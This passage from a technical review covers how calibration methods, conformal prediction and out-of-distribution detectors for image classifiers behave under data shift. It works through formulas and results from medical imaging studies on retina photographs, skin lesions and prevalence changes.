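The textures halve the error on the new camera but leave the model underconfident on the old one. Temperature scaling makes the model less confident about everything, without distinguishing between the cameras, which helps if accuracy is about to fall but does harm otherwise. Roschewitz and colleagues found this kind of trade-off on five of the eight collections, three of them medical.

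More elaborate corrections give each image its own temperature, which could in principle avoid the trade-off. One of them, energy-based calibration, also uses textures, but plain temperature scaling did at least as well with the same textures. Density-aware calibration (DAC), which uses an image's distance from the training examples, helped substantially on mammograms but made some corrections worse on tissue slides.

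After fine-tuning, foundation models (networks already trained on very large general collections) were substantially better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. The advantage came from the earlier training rather than size, since larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Corrections still helped foundation models, and temperature scaling with textures gave them the best average calibration across familiar and shifted data on six of the eight collections.

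Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration further. But adding textures often made these ensembles' calibration worse, probably because averaging had already lowered their confidence. The best results overall came from fine-tuning several foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each and then averaging their predictions.

These results are more encouraging for calibration than those from 2019. But they are averages over shifts for which the researchers had the true labels. A hospital with a new scanner does not know how much error remains until it has labelled some of the new images.

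### Calibrated models far from their data

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested models on inputs much further from the training data. They generated the data themselves, so they knew the correct probability at every point. Each input was a point on a plane, and the probability of each of two classes depended on the point's distance from the centre. Most points lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre, but the researchers also tested the models on points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units away.

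One study compared four methods based on neural networks, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, with two Bayesian statistical methods. All six were reasonably well calibrated on points similar to the training data. Far from that data, the neural networks usually gave one class a probability close to 100% with almost no uncertainty, as the theorem of Hein and colleagues on ReLU networks would suggest. The Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that assumes nearby points have similar probabilities, gave about 50% with high uncertainty. The other Bayesian method also gave high uncertainty, but its probabilities moved away from 50% as the training set grew.

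Replacing the ReLU units with a bounded alternative only sometimes made the networks more uncertain far from the training data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from such simple data. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a model can be well calibrated on a test set and yet overconfident on inputs unlike its training data.

The more cautious methods were not always closer to the truth. On one of the two main data sets, the networks' probabilities at the edge of the familiar data almost perfectly matched the correct ones, while the statistical methods stayed too close to 50%. A simple formula shows why caution and calibration can conflict. If s of N similar lesions were melanomas, a Bayesian estimate of the probability for the next one is

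$$\frac{s + a}{N + 2a}$$

where a is the strength of a prior belief that both classes are equally likely. After a single melanoma, the estimate is 100% if a is 0 and 67% if a is 1. Only the first setting is correct on average over repeated samples, which is what calibration requires, but it makes the model certain after one case. The second starts at 50% when there are no cases, as a cautious doctor might want, but it is biased towards 50%. With thousands of similar cases the difference hardly matters. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore recommend discussing calibration where data are plentiful separately from predictions where data are scarce.

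### Using an anomaly score to adjust confidence

If a single temperature makes the model less confident about everything, an obvious improvement is to raise the temperature only for inputs that look unusual. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, did this for a small self-driving car. A network estimated from the camera image how likely the car was to stay on the track. A second network, trained to compress and reconstruct normal images, supplied an anomaly score ρ between 0 and 1, which was high if it reconstructed the recent images badly. A further score δ measured unusual steering and motion. The temperature was

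$$T = T_0 \, e^{w_1 \rho + w_2 \delta}$$

where the engineers fitted T₀ to normal driving, then fitted the weights w₁ and w₂ to a mixture of normal and artificially altered data. Suppose T₀ and w₁ are both 1 and δ is 0. A confidence of 95% stays the same for an ordinary image, but falls to about 75% if ρ is 1.

The researchers tested the method with darkness, blur, steering errors and processing delays, none of which they had used to fit it. The average ECE was 0.274 with no correction, 0.218 with temperature scaling, 0.184 with DAC and 0.116 with the new method. Some of the improvement came from averaging the predictions for each image and eight slightly altered copies of it, which by itself gave an ECE of 0.162. Adding ρ lowered this to 0.116, and δ made no further difference to the average. The two scores together also separated unusual images from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.834, compared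 with 0.542 for MSP.

Here OOD detection improves calibration, which weakens the case for treating the two as alternatives. But the method assumes that images with the same anomaly score are equally unreliable, whatever made them unusual. A harmless change in lighting could therefore lower the classifier's confidence as much as a dangerous blur.

Training can also improve both properties. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, first train a network to place images of the same class close together in its internal representation. They then freeze that part and train only the final layer, with a loss that may include a penalty for miscalibration. On CIFAR-100, the ECE was 5.20%, compared with 5.95% under ordinary training. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images (photographs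 of house numbers) that a network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted as familiar fell from 30.5% to 16.3%.

The gains depended on the loss. With one calibration loss, the share of house-number images wrongly accepted as familiar rose from 12.1% to 20.8%, and with another training method the ECE on CIFAR-100 worsened from 5.5% to 27.0%. The ECE figures were measured on familiar images, so they do not show that calibration would survive a change in the data.

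### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction seems to offer a way out, because it comes with a mathematical guarantee that holds for any model. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, and the guarantee concerns how often the set contains the true label. Researchers call this share coverage, but it differs from the share of cases a model answers, so "hit rate" is a clearer name. If C(X) is the set for input X, the guarantee is

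$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. In the simplest version, the engineer takes labelled cases that the model did not train on and scores each one, for example as one minus the probability the model gave to the true label. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. The set for a new patient then contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

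The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The score of the new patient's true label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds however good or bad the model is, but it fails if the new patient comes from a different distribution. If a new camera makes the model give lower probabilities to true labels, new scores will tend to have high ranks. If the new patient has a keratosis and the only possible labels are melanoma and nevus, no set can contain the true label. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of exchangeability "all too common".

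Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested conformal prediction's guarantee on tissue slides from five clinics. It held for new slides from the three clinics that supplied the training data but failed for the other two. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from those two clinics restored it. The guarantee also failed when the researchers changed how common each class was, without altering any image.

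This can happen because the guarantee is only an average. In their experiments on skin lesions, the sets contained the true label more often than promised for nevi and less often for melanomas. Suppose the sets contain the true label for 95% of nevi and 70% of melanomas. If 80% of lesions are nevi and the rest are melanomas, the overall rate is the promised 90%. If only half are nevi, it falls to 82.5%.

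In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, the hit rate fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% on patients from another source. The study recommends tracking the hit rate as a warning of shift, but a hospital can calculate it only after learning the true diagnoses. A high hit rate on validation data does not guarantee a high one later. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of COVID-19, reports hit rates of 84% to 99.9% on validation data and 12% to 100% on later test data.

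Repairing the hit rate usually makes the sets larger. In the COVID-19 study, an adaptive method restored the average hit rate but made the sets much less informative. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses unlabelled images from the new setting to recover part of the lost hit rate, again with larger sets. A larger set can still be useful when there are many classes, but Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" may give a doctor no useful information.

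### When a disease becomes rarer

A change in how common a disease is gives advocates of calibration their best example. Suppose a calibrated model comes from a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and a hospital uses it where only 2% do. The disease looks the same in both places, and so do healthy patients. By Bayes' rule, if the prevalence changes from a to b, the probability p should change to p′, where

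$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b/(1-b)}{a/(1-a)}$$

The last factor is (2/98)/(10/90), or about 0.18. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.18 and the correct probability is about 16%.

| Reported risk | Correct risk at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 7% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 62% |

If doctors treat everyone with a reported risk above 10%, they will now treat patients with reported risks between 10% and 38%, whose true risk is below the threshold. An OOD detector does not help, because no patient looks unfamiliar. Let f₁(x) be how often a sick patient produces the image x, and f₀(x) how often a healthy one does. The frequency of x in the new hospital, relative to the old clinic, is

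$$\frac{0.02\, f_1(x) + 0.98\, f_0(x)}{0.10\, f_1(x) + 0.90\, f_0(x)} \le \frac{0.98}{0.90} \approx 1.09$$

No image or group of images is more than 9% more common in the new clinic than in the old one. Any detector that flagged 5% of patients in the old clinic will therefore flag at most 5.4% in the new one. A detector that scores one image at a time gives an image the same score in both clinics, even though the correct probability for that image has changed.

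Temperature scaling also fails, because it leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged. The difference between the logits is zero, and dividing it by any temperature still gives zero. The correction required is a constant shift in the log-odds, here about −1.69.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical imaging tasks. They scale the logits by a temperature and add a constant to each, fitting both on the old labelled images, with each class weighted to match its expected prevalence. This needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no labelled images from the new hospital. Calibration error stayed close to zero even when the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, whereas temperature scaling alone was not enough. On the two-class tasks, the correction lowered the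 error rate by 25% on average compared with no recalibration, and it still worked when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. Developers rarely take this step; of 53 earlier papers that used the same data, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

Someone still has to notice that the prevalence has changed, and a monitor can do this by looking at many patients together. Suppose the model gives a positive result for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If prevalence fell from 10% to 2%, the share of positive results would fall from 18% to 11.6%. That drop would be clear after 1,000 patients, even without any diagnoses. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on the early detection of oesophageal cancer, cites a recent method that detects such shifts automatically, but says the problem gets too little attention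 in common approaches to model development.

The correction also works only if the disease looks the same as before. If it is rarer because doctors now catch it earlier, the remaining cases may be milder and harder to see, and adjusting for prevalence alone would then leave the probabilities wrong.

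## Whether unfamiliar inputs can be detected reliably

An OOD detector protects patients only from the unfamiliar inputs it catches. On some benchmarks, detectors catch almost all of them. Critics argue that most detectors depend on a network trained to tell the known classes apart, and that this training doesn't require the network to learn what separates those classes from everything else. Results vary greatly with how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the familiar ones.

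### How the main detectors work

The simplest detectors use only the classifier's logits, z. If a higher score means a less familiar input, the MSP and energy scores are

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which the softmax function discards. The three invented lesions with logits of (9, 7), (2, 0) and (−7, −9) all have an MSP of 0.88, but their energy scores are −9.1, −2.1 and 6.9, so an energy detector would flag the third first. This works only if the network produces lower logits for unfamiliar inputs, and ReLU networks can produce higher ones far from their training data.

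Other detectors use the features h(x), the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from h(x) to the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes how features vary within classes, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which they vary little. A lesion 3 units from the average nevus scores 1 if nevi have a standard deviation of 3 in that direction, and 36 if the standard deviation is 0.5. The score is sensitive to the length of the feature vector, so *Mahalanobis++* (2025) first rescales feature vectors to the same length, which improved detection across many networks and data sets.

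The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training example. It requires no assumption about the shape of each class, but the hospital has to store the features of its training images.

Outlier exposure changes the training itself. The engineer adds a collection of known outliers and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Bigr]$$

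The added term, weighted by α, favours equal probabilities on an outlier x′, as does the loss that Dhamija and colleagues use. After training, MSP should therefore be low for outliers. According to *AP-OOD* (2026), outliers that fully represent those encountered in use are hard to find, so developers usually train with a large and varied collection instead.

### The argument that classifiers answer the wrong question

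Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better detection scores will not solve the problem. Logits indicate how uncertain a network is about which known class an input belongs to. Features indicate how unusual the input is in a representation learned only to separate those classes. Neither gives the probability that the input comes from a different distribution.

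In one experiment, researchers trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs to tell cats from vehicles, and its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

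Detectors based on logit scores can flag familiar inputs as unfamiliar and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so it is reasonable for a network to have low confidence in any one label. Li and colleagues found that logit scores separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also had as much confidence in their labels for pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as in their labels for familiar photographs.

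With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones across 14 networks and three unfamiliar data sets. Researchers usually call this miss rate FPR@95 because they treat familiar inputs as the positive class. It differs from the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

### What the features contain

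Li and colleagues tested how much a better score could achieve, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images. For each combination, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on other images from the same sets. Unlike a real detector, the oracle had examples of the unfamiliar images to learn from. It still could not fully separate the harder sets from the familiar images, and Li and colleagues describe the remaining error as irreducible for any method based on those features.

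This claim is slightly too strong, because a more flexible oracle might find patterns that a linear one misses. In practice, the difference may be small. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained similar oracles on 11 ImageNet networks, and the average AUROC was 0.989 for a linear oracle and 0.991 for a small neural network.

Detection also depends on which features are used. The Mahalanobis score uses every direction in the feature space, though only a few may distinguish a given kind of unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the directions in which familiar and unfamiliar features together varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best detection. This raised the score's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but they could make the choice only because they already had the unfamiliar images. The choice also failed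 to transfer to other unfamiliar images. For one network, the 32 directions that improved detection of one unfamiliar set made detection of textures and nature photographs much worse.

Lee and Kang measured how much performance detectors lose in this way. They fitted detectors on known outliers, then tested them on either other images from the same outlier data sets or a data set not used for fitting. The table shows average AUROCs.

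| Detector | ImageNet, same outlier sets | ImageNet, new set | CIFAR-100, same outlier sets | CIFAR-100, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance score fitted without outliers | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Linear classifier on 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Linear classifier on all features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognise particular data sets. On ImageNet, a small part of the gain carried over to new outliers. On CIFAR-100, the detector that had learned most from known outliers did worse on new outliers than a score that had used no known outliers.

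Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically. Let Δ be the displacement from the average familiar features to the average features of the new outliers, measured in standard deviations. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the corresponding displacement for the outliers used in fitting. A linear detector then loses

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert\, (1 - \cos\theta)$$

of its separation when it meets the new outliers. If Δ has a length of 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5. With normally distributed scores, that lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.86.

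### Proposed remedies

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that this improves detection. But even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a near-OOD set, and the best practical detector did worse. Some of the gains from scale may also come from earlier training on the supposedly unfamiliar classes, since detection improved sharply when the earlier training data included them.

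One objection to using ensembles and Bayesian methods to detect unfamiliar inputs is that disagreement among plausible networks shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited photographs of moles and melanomas, the networks might all agree on how to classify a keratosis, which is neither. In a small Bayesian experiment, detection did get worse as the amount of familiar training data increased. However, a flexible enough set of networks could still disagree about keratoses.

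Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. It lowered accuracy on altered images of the known classes by more than 10%, so a hospital that wants its classifier to cope with a new camera might lose more than it gains. Adding an extra class for outliers also worked less well on inputs unlike the training outliers. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but was bad at detecting hamsters and mice.

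The probability that an input is unfamiliar depends both on how often the training process would produce it and on how often unfamiliar cases look like it. A generative model estimates only the first, p(x). In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model centred far below 0 flags only high values and has an AUROC of 0.92.

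If the unfamiliar values had a mean of −2 instead, the perfect model would still have an AUROC of 0.86, but the wrong one's would be 0.08. An accurate model is therefore a sensible choice when the unfamiliar inputs aren't known in advance, though another model may be better at detecting the ones that arrive. Results can be much worse with real images. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet detected nature photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures.

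### Results on current benchmarks

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that a detector can be useful without being perfect, and that strong networks now miss far fewer than two thirds of unfamiliar images on most benchmarks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on a large network with high accuracy on ImageNet. The NINCO, SSB-hard, OpenImage-O and Textures sets below are part of OpenOOD. The researchers assembled the last set below from 655 images in ImageNet's validation data that turned out to belong to none of its classes.

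| Unfamiliar images | Kind | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | Far-OOD | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far-OOD | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near-OOD | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near-OOD | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near-OOD | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic because they use whichever detector did best on each set, and a hospital would have to choose one in advance. But some of the older sets contain images that do show ImageNet classes, so a detector that correctly accepts those images is scored as missing them.

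Smaller networks do worse. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports miss rates on OpenOOD for an 18-layer network. Its method, also called AOE, modifies outlier exposure, which trains a network to give every class equal probability when the input is an outlier. AOE instead trains the network towards a softened version of its own prediction, so it can still rate a school bus as more like a truck than a cat.

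| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP | Energy | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 48.2% | 61.3% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 31.7% | 41.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 54.8% | 55.6% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 58.7% | 56.6% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near-OOD | 54.8% | 60.2% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far-OOD | 35.4% | 34.9% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

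On CIFAR-100, outlier exposure greatly reduced misses on near-OOD images but hardly changed them on far-OOD images. This is probably because the training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, as did one of the two near-OOD test sets, although their classes differed. If so, some of the improvement comes from recognising the source of the images, as Lee and Kang would predict.

Vision-language models allow a different approach, because they learn from captions that describe many things besides the known classes. A developer can give such a model a list of "negative" labels for things outside those classes and flag any image that matches them better than the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this with eight models on their difficult set. The average miss rate was 77.8% without negative labels and 58.6% with labels that a language model had suggested. It fell to 13.8% when the negative labels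 were the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The models could recognise most of the objects, but only if someone had named them in advance. Dermatologists can list most skin conditions, so this may be easier in a skin clinic than for everyday photographs, provided the model has learned what the rare conditions look like.

Even these models miss a much larger share of near-OOD images than of far-OOD images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports miss rates on OpenOOD of 60.9% for NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, and 18.2% for Textures, a far-OOD dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its method missed only 0.01% of handwritten digits.

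Some poor near-OOD results come from mistakes in the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector whose AUROC on scanned documents was 0.326, well below chance. The class treated as unfamiliar, memos, was in the training data, so the detector was correct to score it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But in 19 correctly built tests, a classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar inputs separated them better than any detector that was not, which supports the main argument of Li and colleagues.

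The argument is much weaker if developers can collect inputs like those the system will meet. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) train a classifier to be less confident on unlabelled images from the place where it will be used. These may include both familiar and unfamiliar images, but the ordinary training loss raises confidence again on the familiar ones. Suppose a two-class model is trained with familiar images equally common in the labelled and unlabelled sets, and the added loss has a weight of 0.5. The combined loss is then lowest when confidence is 83% for a clear melanoma and 50% for an unknown condition. Choi and colleagues prove that a confidence threshold can then separate familiar from unfamiliar images, if the two groups don't overlap and the unknown conditions resemble those in the unlabelled images.

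### Why most flags may be false

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 80% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 80 + 495 = 575 flags. Only 80 of them, or 14%, are right. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs, d the share of them that the detector catches and a the share of familiar inputs it flags, the share of flags that are right is

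$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

| Unfamiliar inputs | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 50% | 94% |

Benchmarks tend to resemble the last row. OpenOOD, for example, compares 50,000 familiar ImageNet photographs with 49,000 unfamiliar ones from SSB-hard. AUROC does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so it does not reveal the problem. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector has an AUROC of 0.96, yet it raises about six false flags for every correct one.

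The flags are still informative, because a flagged input is about 65 times as likely to be unfamiliar as an unflagged one. Only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged inputs are unfamiliar. But staff who find nothing unusual in six out of seven flagged cases may stop looking carefully. Even a perfect OOD detector would not catch the model's errors on familiar inputs.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of a detector's flags correct, but the detector misses more unfamiliar inputs. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces 3.1 million images for testing detectors, reports results at two thresholds. On its near-OOD images, the GRAM detector missed 35.7% when it flagged 5% of familiar images, and 54.6% when it flagged 1%. If 1% of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, the looser threshold would produce 559 flags, 64 of them correct, and the stricter one would produce 144, 45 of them correct. Staff would have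 about a quarter as many cases to check, but the system would miss 19 more unfamiliar inputs.

### Setting a threshold without knowing what will arrive

Thresholds that accept the same share of familiar images can catch very different shares of unfamiliar ones. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, every threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, but the best detector caught 94% of the unfamiliar images in one set and 35% in another.

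Testing on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps only if the examples are numerous and representative. The standard error of a measured miss rate m is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of unfamiliar examples. With 655 images it is at most 2 percentage points, but a clinic with 20 photographs of keratoses could have a standard error of 11 points. A larger sample of keratoses would still reveal nothing about a different condition.

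In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) warn that designers may not know the environment in which a system will work. Their example is a car built for Europe, whose sign detector might encounter a rare European sign or a Chinese one. Collecting more European photographs would help with the rare sign, but the designers might never think to test the detector on a Chinese one.

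Tuning a detector on known outliers is safest when it has few parameters to tune. Lee and Kang found that using one outlier data set to choose a single constant in a detection score did not inflate the results on other sets. But they measured this with AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so a threshold chosen the same way might still be wrong for new outliers.

A hospital can instead start from its workload. If dermatologists have time to review 30 of every 600 cases, it can set the threshold to flag the most unusual 5%. It can then compare the number of flags with the number it expected. If f is the share of all inputs that the detector flags in use, then

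$$\pi \ge \frac{f-a}{1-a}$$

because the detector can't catch more than all of the unfamiliar inputs. In the example above, f is 5.75% and a is 5%, so at least 0.8% of the inputs must be unfamiliar. The estimate fails if a has changed, since a new camera could double the number of flags on ordinary moles without any new disease.

The hospital can count the unfamiliar inputs the detector caught by reviewing the flagged cases. To estimate how many it missed, the hospital has to check a random sample of unflagged cases. In this example, a sample of 500 would contain only about one missed input.

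## What studies in medicine have found

Medical researchers have tested calibration, out-of-distribution detection and referral mostly on stored images and records with known diagnoses. They can count the errors that a referral would have caught, but they can't tell what a doctor would have done with the case. The results depend heavily on how the new patients differ from those in the training data.

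### Referral of uncertain retina photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Filos and colleagues trained networks on EyePACS, an American collection of retina photographs, to recognise cases serious enough to threaten sight. They simulated referral by removing the 30% or 50% of test photographs that a network was least certain about, then measured its accuracy on the rest. They repeated the test on photographs from India, taken with different equipment. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended the work to networks about ten times as large.

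The table gives error rates for an ordinary network and for an ensemble that uses Monte Carlo dropout. Referring cases at random would not change the error rate.

| Study and photographs | Ordinary, no referral | Ordinary, half referred | Dropout ensemble, no referral | Dropout ensemble, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filos and colleagues, United States | 15.8% | 13.9% | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Filos and colleagues, India | 23.5% | 22.5% | 20.6% | 12.9% |
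| Band and colleagues, United States | 11.4% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Band and colleagues, India | 13.8% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% |

If referring a share τ of the cases changes the error rate from e to e′, the share of all errors among the referred cases is

$$1 - (1-\tau)\,\frac{e'}{e}$$

In the earlier study, the half of the American photographs that the ordinary network was least sure about contained 56% of its errors, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. For the dropout ensemble, the least certain half contained 74% of the errors, which seemed to strongly support methods that capture epistemic uncertainty. With the larger networks, the figures were 82% for the ordinary network and 87% for the ensemble, so most of the ensemble's advantage disappeared.

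The dropout ensemble's uncertainty was useful on the Indian photographs in the first study but almost worthless in the second. The larger ordinary network had an error rate of 14.6% on the 30% of Indian photographs it was most certain about, no better than without referral. The reason isn't clear, because the two studies differed in how they prepared the images as well as in the size of the networks.

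The failure of referral did not show up in AUROC, the usual measure of diagnostic performance. The ordinary network's AUROC for the disease was 0.87 on American photographs and 0.92 on Indian ones. Nearly every method also met the British National Health Service's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on the Indian photographs. Referral did work for one ensemble, which used mean-field variational inference, a Bayesian method that gives each weight its own bell-shaped distribution. Its error rate on Indian photographs fell from 13.0% to 6.3% when half were referred. But it was less accurate than the dropout ensemble on American photographs, so a hospital that chose a model from American results would probably not have chosen it.

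Neither recalibration nor out-of-distribution detection would have helped much in India. The dropout ensemble's calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.09, and temperature scaling with labelled Indian photographs could presumably have lowered it, but scaling would not have changed which patients the ordinary network referred. That network's uncertainty tended to be lower for Indian photographs than for American ones, so it was a poor way to detect them (AUROC 0.376). A separate detector might have recognised the Indian photographs, which are noisier, but flagging them all would have sent every patient to a doctor, including the 86% whom the network had diagnosed correctly.

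### Disease more severe than in the training data

Band and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with at most moderate retinopathy and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe cases. Every severe case belongs to the "sight-threatening" class, so the network is right whenever it predicts that class for one of them. The last column of the table below shows accuracy averaged over all referral rates, on a mixture of equal numbers of familiar and severe cases.

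| Method | Severe cases recognised | ECE on severe cases | AUROC, severe against familiar cases | Average accuracy with referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.4% | 0.23 | 0.440 | 93.1% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 74.5% | 0.15 | 0.568 | 93.4% |
| Dropout ensemble | 87.4% | 0.03 | 0.383 | 97.4% |
| Radial ensemble | 54.4% | 0.15 | 0.797 | 85.2% |

The radial ensemble, which uses a variant of mean-field inference, was the best at flagging severe cases by its uncertainty, but it was the worst model to use because it misclassified nearly half of them. When the half of the severe cases it was least certain about were referred, its accuracy on the rest rose only to 58%, so its uncertainty indicated severity but not error. The dropout ensemble was the best calibrated but did worse than chance at flagging severe cases.

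Band and colleagues had expected a good model to classify severe cases correctly but with more uncertainty. The better models were often more certain on these cases, which makes sense if severe retinopathy mostly looks like a stronger form of moderate retinopathy. Anyone who chose a model by its out-of-distribution detection score would have picked the radial ensemble and missed more disease. However, the ensemble's results varied widely between training runs, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution.

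A few examples of the new cases can help even if the network never trains on them. When the researchers used some severe cases to choose the training settings, the share of severe cases that the ensemble of ordinary networks recognised rose from 74.5% to 83.1%, and its ECE on them fell from 0.15 to 0.07. Developers can only do this for changes someone has foreseen.

### Skin conditions missing from the training data

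The case for detection is much stronger in dermatology, where a patient may have a condition that the classifier has no label for. Roy and colleagues used 14,427 cases from 17 clinics in California and Hawaii. They treated the most common conditions as familiar and divided the rare ones into separate groups for training, validation and testing. The test set had 1,192 common cases and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions absent from the model's training data. Common and rare cases came from the same clinics, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising where a photograph came from.

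Their method gives each rare condition in the training data its own class and adds up the probabilities of these classes to get an unfamiliarity score. The training loss is

$$-\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(g \mid x)$$

where y is the exact condition and g records only whether it is common or rare. The second term rewards the network for putting probability on any of the rare classes when it sees a rare condition. This should help with a new one that matches none of them exactly.

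| Method | AUROC, rare against common | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One extra class for all rare conditions | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| A class for each rare condition, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Best ensemble of five networks | 0.830 | 76.3% |

The results depended heavily on the weight λ. At λ = 1, accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5% and the AUROC to 0.713, slightly below that of MSP. Training on a wider variety of rare conditions also helped. With 17, the AUROC was 0.731, and it was still rising when the researchers reached all 68. Examples of known outliers therefore helped with new ones here, probably because rare skin conditions have more in common with each other than the outliers in most benchmarks do.

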